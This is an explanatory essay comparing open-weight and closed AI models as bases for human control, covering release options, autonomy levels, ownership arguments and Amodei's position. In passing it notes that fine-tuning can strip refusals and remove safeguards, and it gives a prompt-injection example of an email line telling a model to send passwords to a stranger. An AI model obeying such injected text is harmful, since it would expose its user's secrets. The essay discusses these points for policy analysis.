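# Open-weight and closed AI models as a basis for human control over AI decisions

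## Open-weight and closed models, and what it means to control their decisions

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and everyone else uses it by sending requests over the internet. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, while Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. Organisations use both kinds for consequential work, such as drafting legal documents, writing medical notes and running software that buys things online.

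People who want humans to stay in charge of AI systems disagree about whether open-weight or closed models help more. Some argue that a person who can download, inspect and retrain a model has more control over it than a person who rents access on a company's terms. Others answer that once a company publishes a model, it can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw it, and no one else can either. They disagree partly because "control" can mean looking inside a model, altering it, switching it off or continuing to use it, and because the person using the model, the company that made it or a government could each have that control.

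A "decision" in this debate is either an output that somebody acts on, such as a ranking of loan applicants or a suggested diagnosis, or an action that the software takes itself, such as placing an order with a shop. Calling these decisions does not imply that a model deliberates as a person would.

### Weights, training and hosted access

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Given a stretch of text, a language model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every word that might come next, and the software builds its answer by picking one word at a time.

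An algorithm sets a model's weights during training, rather than a person entering them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the process. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it gets one wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the model's connections. The largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then changes the same weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. Developers also use this later stage to reward outputs that people prefer and penalise others, which is largely how a model learns to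 refuse some requests.

Much of the argument over open weights follows from the fact that fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training. Someone who downloads a finished model gets the result of the expensive pre-training and can then redo the fine-tuning cheaply. For example, a clinic can teach the model the clinic's own vocabulary, and someone else can train it to stop refusing requests.

A large model is still awkward to own because it needs a lot of storage, as well as chips to run it. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, which would take up three terabytes at one byte each. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, gives 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 753 billion for GLM-5.2, two other Chinese open-weight models. Smaller models are available but less capable. According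 to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below.

Many people who use open-weight models rent access to them from hosting companies. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such companies. An OpenRouter customer has much the same access as a customer of a closed model, but if the host raises its prices or drops the model, the customer can take the same weights to another host or buy the hardware to run them.

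Hosted access usually runs through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's software sends text to the provider's computers, which run the model and send text back. The provider's system often includes more than the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden instructions that the provider adds before the user's request, filters on the output, web search and hidden reasoning steps. The paper defines a closed model as the whole concealed procedure, since an outsider cannot tell which part of it produced a given answer. To count as open-weight under the paper's definition, a model must come with its complete weights, a full account of its architecture and enough code to obtain its probabilities for any input.

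### The range of release options

Developers have several options between keeping a model entirely inside the company and releasing it with everything needed to rebuild it. The table follows the scale that Bengio and colleagues set out. Its last example comes from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), which also names Pythia, SmolLM and Marin as models of the same type.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
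|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: they cannot interact with the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Train a version for their own needs through the provider's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
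| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Also run the training code and study the data, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Use, change and share weights, data and code without restriction | OLMo (Ai2) |

For questions of control, the biggest step on this scale is between a fine-tuning API and a download. A fine-tuning customer changes how the model behaves, but the provider keeps the new weights and can reject training examples, monitor how the customer uses the result and close the account. Someone with a downloaded copy can train it in any way, and the provider cannot cut off their access by closing an account.

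Companies and journalists often call downloadable models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, and usually with a licence that has few restrictions. Most developers of open-weight models withhold both the training code and the data, and Meta's Llama licence adds restrictive conditions, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for the term. None included the account of training data that the definition requires. Some models fall in between, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which Lambert says come with much, but not all, of their training data.

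*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its code and data. A person with only the weights can alter a behaviour but cannot trace what in the training produced it, which is one reason some researchers want the data published as well. The paper also questions whether licences restrain anyone once the weights have been released, citing the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it. It argues that physical access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal terms.

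### Four powers and three holders

Control over a model's decisions consists of four powers. The power to see is the ability to find out how the model arrives at its outputs. The power to change is the ability to make it decide differently by fine-tuning it or editing its weights. The power to stop is the ability to block a single decision before it takes effect and to end the model's use. The power to keep is the ability to go on using the model unaltered for as long as one likes.

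Keeping a model is the least obvious of these, but it matters because a closed model's provider can change or retire it. Michaelov and colleagues cite measurements of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. An organisation that tested one of these models in March could have been relying on a rather different one by summer, under the same name. A downloaded model stays the same, provided someone stores the file and can afford to run it.

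Three parties can hold these powers: the developer, the user or deployer (the person or organisation that uses a model in a product or decision process), and a public authority such as a regulator or court. With a closed model, the developer starts with all four powers and decides which to give customers, and an authority can direct its orders to one company. With an open-weight model, each deployer can inspect, change, stop and keep its own copy, though it can't inspect the model fully if it lacks the training data. The developer has none of these powers over copies that others run.

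When a user gains control over a model, the developer can lose it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming patients by urgency, and the developer discovers that the model underrates chest pain in women. If the model is closed, the developer can correct it for every customer at once. The hospital gets the repair without doing anything, but it also gets the next update, including one it has had no time to test. If the hospital runs a downloaded copy, it keeps the model its staff tested, including the fault, until they change it. The developer can publish corrected weights, but Bengio and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt them. A health regulator that wants the fault fixed everywhere then has to reach every hospital running its own copy.

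A claim that open weights increase or reduce human control is therefore incomplete unless the person making it specifies which power they mean and who holds it.

### Whether the weights are public and whether the system acts alone

An AI agent's autonomy doesn't depend on who can download the underlying model, though people often confuse worries about agents with worries about open models. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and allowed to take a series of actions with little or no approval between them. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe autonomy as the exercise of a system's capacities "without external control or intervention", in varying degrees. They give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and dangerous if it had to consult a person before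 swerving. They argue that more autonomy leaves less room for human oversight.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They sort agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. To show that the choice is free, they hold the model, the tools and the task fixed (the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the role:

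- With the user as operator, the person plans the work and the agent suggests search terms or completes code when asked.
- With the user as collaborator, both work from a shared plan, and the person can take over any part at any time.
- With the user as consultant, the agent plans and works for long stretches. The person can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the work over directly.

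The person's role shrinks further at the approver level, to giving consent, and at the observer level, to watching. Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from the range of things it can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised is highly autonomous but can do very little. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback can do a lot but has little autonomy.

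Openness and autonomy can therefore combine in any way:

| | Waits for a person's approval | Acts with little or no approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | A clinic's downloaded model drafts medical notes, and a doctor reads and signs each one | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, works through a controlled security test on its own |
| **Closed** | Microsoft Copilot offers suggestions, and the user decides what to do with them | ChatGPT Agent does most of a task itself and turns to the user for critical choices |

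The clinic example is made up but ordinary, while the GLM-5.3 test is real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model hacked six versions of the Firefox browser without human help in a controlled test, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

Well-known AI products commonly combine a closed model with autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. To qualify, an agent had to perform most of its work independently, make at least three tool calls in a row without help and be able to change things on a computer. Nearly all of the 30 relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The sample leans towards large companies, since a product could meet the impact criterion through its developer's billion-dollar valuation. It also excludes company-internal agents and kits for building agents,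 where open-weight models could well be more common. Even so, the index shows that a closed model does not necessarily have a person checking its work.

The level of autonomy largely determines whether somebody can stop an individual decision before it takes effect. Whether the weights are public determines who can change the model or keep a copy of it. A clerk who must approve every recommendation from a closed model can block any of them but can't change how the model produces them. An engineer who has the weights and lets the model run overnight can change the model but can't block each decision before it takes effect.

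### How far open-weight models trail, and who makes them

In late 2026, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. If the gap were much larger, the choice between them would matter less, because few people would trust open-weight models with important decisions or fear them.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model out, the gap had grown to 93 days. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while Claude Fable 5.2 led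 the closed models with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar gaps at launch: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the next strong open-weight model appears, so the result depends heavily on the date of measurement. An average is steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a mean lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many tests. The gap in scores has varied more. At the start of September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 to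 12 points behind the top closed models. The two figures are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, but Anthropic had also released a stronger model.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. This is possibly because some developers tune their models towards the public questions, in which case the private tests are the better guide. The gap also varies by skill. For hacking ability alone, Barry puts it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla reports a wide gap on very long documents. When asked to retrieve several facts from a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight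 DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That result might matter more than any overall index to a hospital or court that handles long files.

All these comparisons use models the public can use. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best downloadable model and the best existing model is probably larger than these comparisons show.

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The main developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. American developers also publish weights, including Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which in August 2025 released its first open-weight models since 2019. But by Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three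 months. Regulators in Washington or Brussels can therefore easily reach the domestic hosts and deployers of the strongest downloadable model, but not its developer, which is a foreign company.

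## The case for models that people can own and change

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay from July 2026, argues that people should own AI models and train the weights to suit themselves. Thinking Machines Lab is an American company that Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded in 2025 with several colleagues. It objects that a handful of companies train most of the AI in use today, freeze it and give everyone the same thing. Set out in steps, its argument is:

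1. The knowledge that work depends on is local, keeps changing and is often impossible to write down, so no central developer can collect it.
2. People's values differ, and a developer who averages them into one set loses much of what people care about.
3. A prompt, the text that a user sends to a model, changes only the surface of its behaviour. The deeper habits are in the weights.
4. If one organisation sets the values of the AI that everyone uses, whoever captures that organisation gains power over everyone.
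5. Therefore, people and organisations should own their models and be able to train the weights, so that many models exist with different values.

The essay contrasts owning a model with renting one, and never uses the phrase "open weights". An organisation could own a model that the public can't download. Some of these steps are reasons to publish weights, while others are only reasons to let customers train the model.

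### Knowledge and values that no developer can collect

The claim about knowledge comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners, however clever, fail because the facts they need are scattered among millions of people. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can put into words. Thinking Machines applies both ideas to a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging shelves and prices. The restaurant next door has different aims and know-how, and a model trained far away lacks those of either restaurant.

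Thinking Machines accepts that AI can sometimes do without local knowledge. The strongest chess programs learn entirely by playing themselves, and AI models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. Neither field involves local knowledge, because the goal can be stated exactly and the rules are the same everywhere. Most work isn't like that. The company cites Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its automated production lines so that they would develop skills they could then teach the machines.

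Training needs data, so it is hard to see how knowledge the chef can't put into words would get into a model's weights. The best reply is that a model can learn from examples and corrections instead of explanations. A chef who rejects nine suggested recipes and keeps the tenth has taught the model something without stating a rule. This only works if the training continues for as long as the chef's ideas keep changing. Thinking Machines wants this kind of continued training, but it offers no measurements of how much know-how a model learns this way.

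A large provider could also collect such corrections from millions of customers and use them all to train one model. Thinking Machines objects on economic grounds that a company selling one model to everybody profits by absorbing what makes each customer distinctive, which gives the customer less reason to develop special knowledge.

Thinking Machines makes a similar claim about values. It says that each lab uses its current flagship model to generate training data for the next one and to score the results, so each generation inherits the traits of the last and every customer gets a model with the same character. The company prefers the example of free speech and free markets, where new ideas compete and nobody has to average what people want at one moment.

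Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, points in *Guardian Angels* (2025) to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues on training models from human preferences. The paper's human judges disagreed up to 35% of the time on simple summaries, and the researchers took this as a reason to use a language model as the judge. Some of the disagreement presumably came from carelessness. But if people disagree this often about a summary, a single standard for harder questions is likely to conflict with the views of many of them.

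### Why prompts might not be enough

Users can already tell a closed model what they value, so Thinking Machines has to explain why they also need to train a model. Its explanation relies on *Guardian Angels*, which proposes models that imitate one person's values and preferences. Each model would learn from that person's emails, chats and answers to its questions, and would keep training while in use.

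Gwern thinks that the examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate something it already learned in training. If training didn't cover a pattern, adding examples won't supply it. Putting 100,000 tokens of Gwern's writing into a prompt doesn't make a chatbot write like Gwern, who blames this partly on the training that gives chatbots their standard personality. A user can also spend an hour correcting a model, but its weights don't change, so it can make the same mistakes in the next session.

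Prompts also create a security problem. A model that follows any text it reads can follow an attacker's instructions, such as a line hidden in an email telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Gwern speculates that a model with one person's values in its weights would resist this, since it would treat the email as something to read and not as an order, much as a careful person treats a phishing message. Thinking Machines argues that anyone who offers one shared model therefore faces a dilemma, because users can give the model their values only if prompts can change it deeply, which would let attackers change it deeply too.

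The evidence for this is thin. Gwern rates confidence in the proposal as only "possible", and the comparison of writing styles is one author's judgement. In summer 2026 Gwern was still exploring a first prototype, a model of under 100 billion weights trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text. *Guardian Angels* also mentions contrary evidence. Models often make better use of information in the prompt than of the same information learned through fine-tuning. A model trained on "A is B" can fail to learn that B is A, and fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. It therefore seems that prompts and training are good at different things, and that training does not always go deeper.

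Gwern's *Guardian Angels* favours tamper-proof cloud servers over local models. Users would reach the servers over an encrypted connection and could check them for interference. Gwern calls local models a "particularly dangerous" temptation, because most people don't want to run servers. Training a model continuously costs more than three times as much as running a frozen one, and Gwern advises designing for a price above $1,000 a month. Thinking Machines cites the essay for the importance of weights, but the essay argues for personal training, which doesn't require public release.

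### Capture and "decentralized alignment"

The political claim is that if one company sets the values of everybody's AI, governments, owners or intruders may want to capture that power, however well the company is run. Citing *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, Thinking Machines adds that the danger grows if AI does most of the valuable work, because the powerful then need less from everyone else.

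Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI. It says the United States has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, and could not have relied on having saintly presidents. The post also compares today's AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which gave way to machines that people could own. But it concedes that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, so people would have to choose decentralisation deliberately.

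Thinking Machines calls its alternative "decentralized alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to follow the goals and values that people intend. A developer usually trains a model towards a single description of good behaviour for all customers. Under decentralized alignment, each owner would instead train a model on their own values. The company imagines many AIs with different origins that would disagree, compete and learn from one another.

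This plan rests on two claims. The first is that a hospital can make its model follow the hospital's values. The second is that the results will be acceptable when the hospital, an insurer and a drug company each have a model that serves its owner. Thinking Machines' comparison with free markets supports the second claim only partly, because markets rely on courts, contracts and competition law to deal with people who pursue their goals at others' expense. The essay doesn't say what would do this among AIs.

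Thinking Machines accepts the objection that someone who can give a model good values can also give it bad ones. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The company answers that safety comes from people continuously making good choices. It promises to give them better tools and to research ways of making models safer without taking away people's ownership.

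That answer works better for accidental harm than for deliberate misuse. Better tools would help a hospital that wants a safe model, but a fraudster who wants a model to write convincing scams wouldn't use them. A provider can refuse to train the fraudster's model, but an owner who holds the weights can train it without anyone's agreement. Thinking Machines has a separate plan for staged release, but its answer to deliberate misuse in this essay is a research aim.

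### Freedom from the state

Human rights campaigners also defend models that people can run themselves. Gladstein (2026) has spent two years helping activists use AI with the Human Rights Foundation. His *Journal of Democracy* article, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to plan a protest before morning. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests. A government can then ask the company for them, or a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs a downloaded model on her laptop, her requests stay there. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people.

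Gladstein's version of the argument adds the state as an opponent. Thinking Machines worries that a company will impose its values on its users, and Gladstein worries that a government will use the company to find those users. Governments also try to cut off access to AI services. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* describes proposed Russian laws that could block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless they run on state-controlled infrastructure. The Human Rights Foundation also reports that China's internet regulator demanded that Apple remove Maple AI, an encrypted AI service, from its App Store. Neither measure deletes a model that someone has already downloaded, although police can still seize the computer that holds it.

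The dissident needs privacy and the ability to keep using her model. She doesn't necessarily need to retrain it, so this argument would hold even if Gwern were wrong about prompts. It is also a much more direct reason to publish weights, because any service the provider runs, including a fine-tuning API, can expose her requests.

However, the model she can run is weak. Gladstein admits that phone-sized models can't yet power the personal agents that activists need, and the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* says that personal devices can't run anything as intelligent as the best ChatGPT or Claude models. One compromise is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that processes encrypted data so that the company running it can't read users' requests. The Human Rights Foundation says that AI in secure enclaves is currently available only with open models, so publishing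 weights can help even people who never download them. But a developer of closed models could in principle offer an enclave too, which would weaken Gladstein's claim that open weights are the "only way" to use AI privately.

Running a model privately doesn't guarantee that its answers serve the user. A Hong Kong activist who runs one of the leading Chinese models might get private answers that the developer has shaped to comply with Chinese law. She would then need to change the model or find someone who has already changed it.

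Access Now, a digital rights organisation, focuses more on the public interest. In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) uses concrete initiatives to argue that openness can give people more agency over AI and support public interest technology. Access Now has also written about LatamGPT, a language model made by and for Latin America. With a project like that, a region or a public institution, rather than Gladstein's solitary dissident, could hold a model and shape it on behalf of many people who will never train one themselves.

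### Independence from a supplier

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July, makes the case for models that organisations can own and change. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270, among them OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to head off American limits on open-weight models.

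The signatories want customers to be able to leave a provider. An organisation that builds its work around a model risks being locked in to its provider, or losing the knowledge and abilities it has built up. If it has the weights, it can test and adapt the model, run it wherever it needs to and keep the improvements. It can also use a cheap specialised model for routine tasks and pay for a more powerful one only when a problem requires it. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

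This gives an organisation a reason to want the weights even if it likes its provider's values. A county court might be happy with a closed model today, but it still has to consider what happens if the provider doubles the price or goes bankrupt. Being able to move elsewhere also strengthens its position in every negotiation. The letter includes no call to end closed models, and Huang wrote in his post that the world needs both kinds. The letter also includes the major concession that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

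An organisation that owns the model file still depends on others. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) warns that access alone provides neither the knowledge to use a model well nor the ability to steer or replace what it depends on. The think tank CFG argues that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The court can keep its current model for years, but it needs engineers to adapt it and a developer to publish a better one.

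That supply depends on a small number of people. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *'I can't wait to get back to work'*). Gladstein writes that while he was gone, industry insiders feared that Nvidia's and America's support for open weights would dwindle.

Several of these advocates stand to make money from what they recommend. Thinking Machines has a product called Tinker, which, according to Contrary Research, handles the computing work of fine-tuning for its users, and the company says it benefits when customers tailor their models. Nvidia sells chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that many buyers who run downloadable models, unlike the largest cloud companies, don't design their own. It also notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do, signed later.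 The arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check them carefully.

### What a fine-tuning API would already provide

A fine-tuning API, which leaves the weights with the provider, would satisfy a good part of the case for ownership:

| Reason for owning a model | Would a fine-tuning API be enough? | What holding the weights adds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is local and tacit | Mostly: customers can train on their own examples and repeat the training as their work changes | They needn't show the examples to a provider |
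| Values differ | Partly: customers can train in their own values, within the provider's rules | They can also train in values that the provider rejects |
| Weights hold deeper habits than prompts | Yes: the training changes weights wherever they are stored | Freedom to use any training method |
| A single place that sets values can be captured | No: whoever captures the provider can change its rules for every customer | Nobody can change the owner's copy remotely |
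| Governments spy on users or block services | No: requests pass through the provider | Requests can stay on the user's own machine |
| Customers become locked in | No: the provider can raise prices or withdraw the model | The owner can change hosts and keep the trained model |

The claims about knowledge and about prompts, which take up much of Thinking Machines' essay, are therefore weak arguments for releasing weights. They show that people should be able to train models, and OpenAI already sells that as a service. The better arguments for releasing weights are that the provider, someone who takes control of it, or a government might later turn against the user.

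Even these arguments don't fully justify public release. A developer could license weights privately to hospitals and courts, which would protect them from lock-in and remote changes while keeping the files off the open internet. The dissident would gain nothing, because a developer would be unlikely to know of her or approve her. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies for a licence, and that gatekeeper could be captured too. Public release removes the gatekeeper, but then no one can refuse the weights to the fraudster.

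Public weights still leave some power centralized. Downloaded models come from the few companies that can afford pre-training, so owners start with behavior that a company chose and then adjust it by fine-tuning. Many people also get their models from the same website, Hugging Face, which Gladstein says Nvidia has acquired. A policy change there would not affect files that people have already downloaded, but new users would have to look elsewhere.

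### Whether owners' control is people's control

Thinking Machines writes about individuals, organisations and humanity as a whole deciding what AI should do, but its proposal gives power to whoever owns a model, who often isn't the person affected by its decisions. Suppose a bank stops renting a closed model and trains its own to assess loans. The bank can now see, change, stop and keep the model, but the loan applicant can't. A regulator acting for the applicant also has more versions to examine.

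The same problem can arise inside an organisation. If a restaurant owner trains a model on the chef's corrections, the owner keeps the model when the chef leaves. Thinking Machines says it wants AI to cultivate people's knowledge rather than extract a snapshot of it and replace it with a standard offering. But a restaurant that owns the weights can do either, and the chef has a say only if an employment contract or a union secures one.

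Some decisions also affect everyone at once, and people who each control their own model don't necessarily control the models' combined effect. If every landlord in a city trains a model to get the highest rent, each landlord fully controls their own model, but tenants face higher rents that none of them chose. Changing that takes a law or a collective agreement. Windows on Theory argues that a model's personality, however good, can't replace the democratic process. The same is true when many owners each choose their own model's personality.

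In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) is similarly suspicious of the industry's public letters and argues that they point toward the same future, although they seem to contradict each other. This is too hasty a judgment of open weights, because Gladstein's dissident benefits from them however much Nvidia earns. But she benefits because she both owns the model and is the person most affected by its answers. The bank's applicants and the landlords' tenants are affected by models that someone else owns, so they need rights over those models.

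## The case for keeping the most capable models behind a provider

The main argument for closed models is that society controls a dangerous technology only if some identifiable party can monitor its use, repair it, withdraw it and answer for the harm it causes. A company that hosts a model can do all four, but once it publishes the weights, nobody can do so for every copy. This matters, for example, to a loan applicant who has a right to complain about a bank's model but still has to find someone who can act on the complaint.

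This argument is about the power of developers and public authorities, and it offers little to a user who wants to keep a model. By monitoring customers' requests, the provider can learn what people do with the model but not how the model arrives at an answer.

### What a host can do, and what ends on release

Suppose a model turns out to be good at finding ways to disable water-treatment plants. If the model is hosted, every request passes through the provider's computers. The provider can check who its customers are, filter their requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why publishing a model's weights removes this protection. A developer can release filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off, and no central party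 sees what they ask. Companies that rent out open-weight models could still monitor their customers, but a customer who objects can switch to one that doesn't.

The provider can also retrain the model to refuse such requests from every customer, whereas people who hold published weights can keep using the old version or undo the correction by fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. But publishing the weights also lets many more people look for flaws, and someone who finds one can fix their own copy without waiting for the developer.

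If the repair fails, the provider can shut the model down for everyone. If the weights have been published, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the files they host. Bengio and colleagues consider such deletion a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but a determined attacker can use a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

If someone attacks a plant anyway, investigators can demand the provider's records, and a court knows which company to question. A published model often passes through several companies. One trains it, a second fine-tunes it, a third combines it with another model and a fourth sells the product, perhaps each in a different country. Casper and colleagues argue that long supply chains make it easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is responsible.

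Still, some accountability survives release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats a company as a manufacturer if it puts its name on a product that contains AI or substantially modifies one. A firm that sold a hospital a faulty triage tool could therefore be liable even if it had downloaded the underlying model for free. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and nobody can sue an attacker they can't identify. Release therefore weakens accountability most when the harm is deliberate.

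Bengio also co-wrote the Casper paper, and Casper helped write the safety report, so the agreement between the two works isn't independent confirmation. But the basic point is hard to dispute, and even Nvidia concedes it in its open letter in favour of open weights.

The argument also assumes that the provider can keep its weights secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Theft would be worse than publication in one respect, because the thieves would have a leading model and could remove its safeguards, while independent researchers and most defenders would still have no copy to study.

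### Amodei's July 2026 position

Critics often say that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes all open weights. A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, made the opposite complaint. It objected that *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long January essay on the dangers of advanced AI, never mentions open models. The post pointed out that most of Amodei's defences (training a model to refuse, monitoring its users and denying access to dangerous people) work only if attackers don't have the weights.

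Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, rattled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of American frontier models. Nvidia's letter followed, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign it. Amodei replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, a statement on Anthropic's website.

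The statement rejects a ban and says that Anthropic has never advocated one. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He describes two fears and explains how much open weights matter to each.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes its models' weights, because the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

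His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk here, because their use is very difficult to restrict or monitor and they are impossible to withdraw. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce this risk, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

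He supports three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

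Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which might make open-weight models safer. He also agrees with much of Nvidia's letter, including its claims that open weights strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control.

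Amodei disagrees with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The example applies less well to software, where a defender with the same model can sometimes find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. Amodei says only that attackers seem at least as likely as defenders to gain the advantage, and that testing should settle the question.

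### What equal testing would mean in practice

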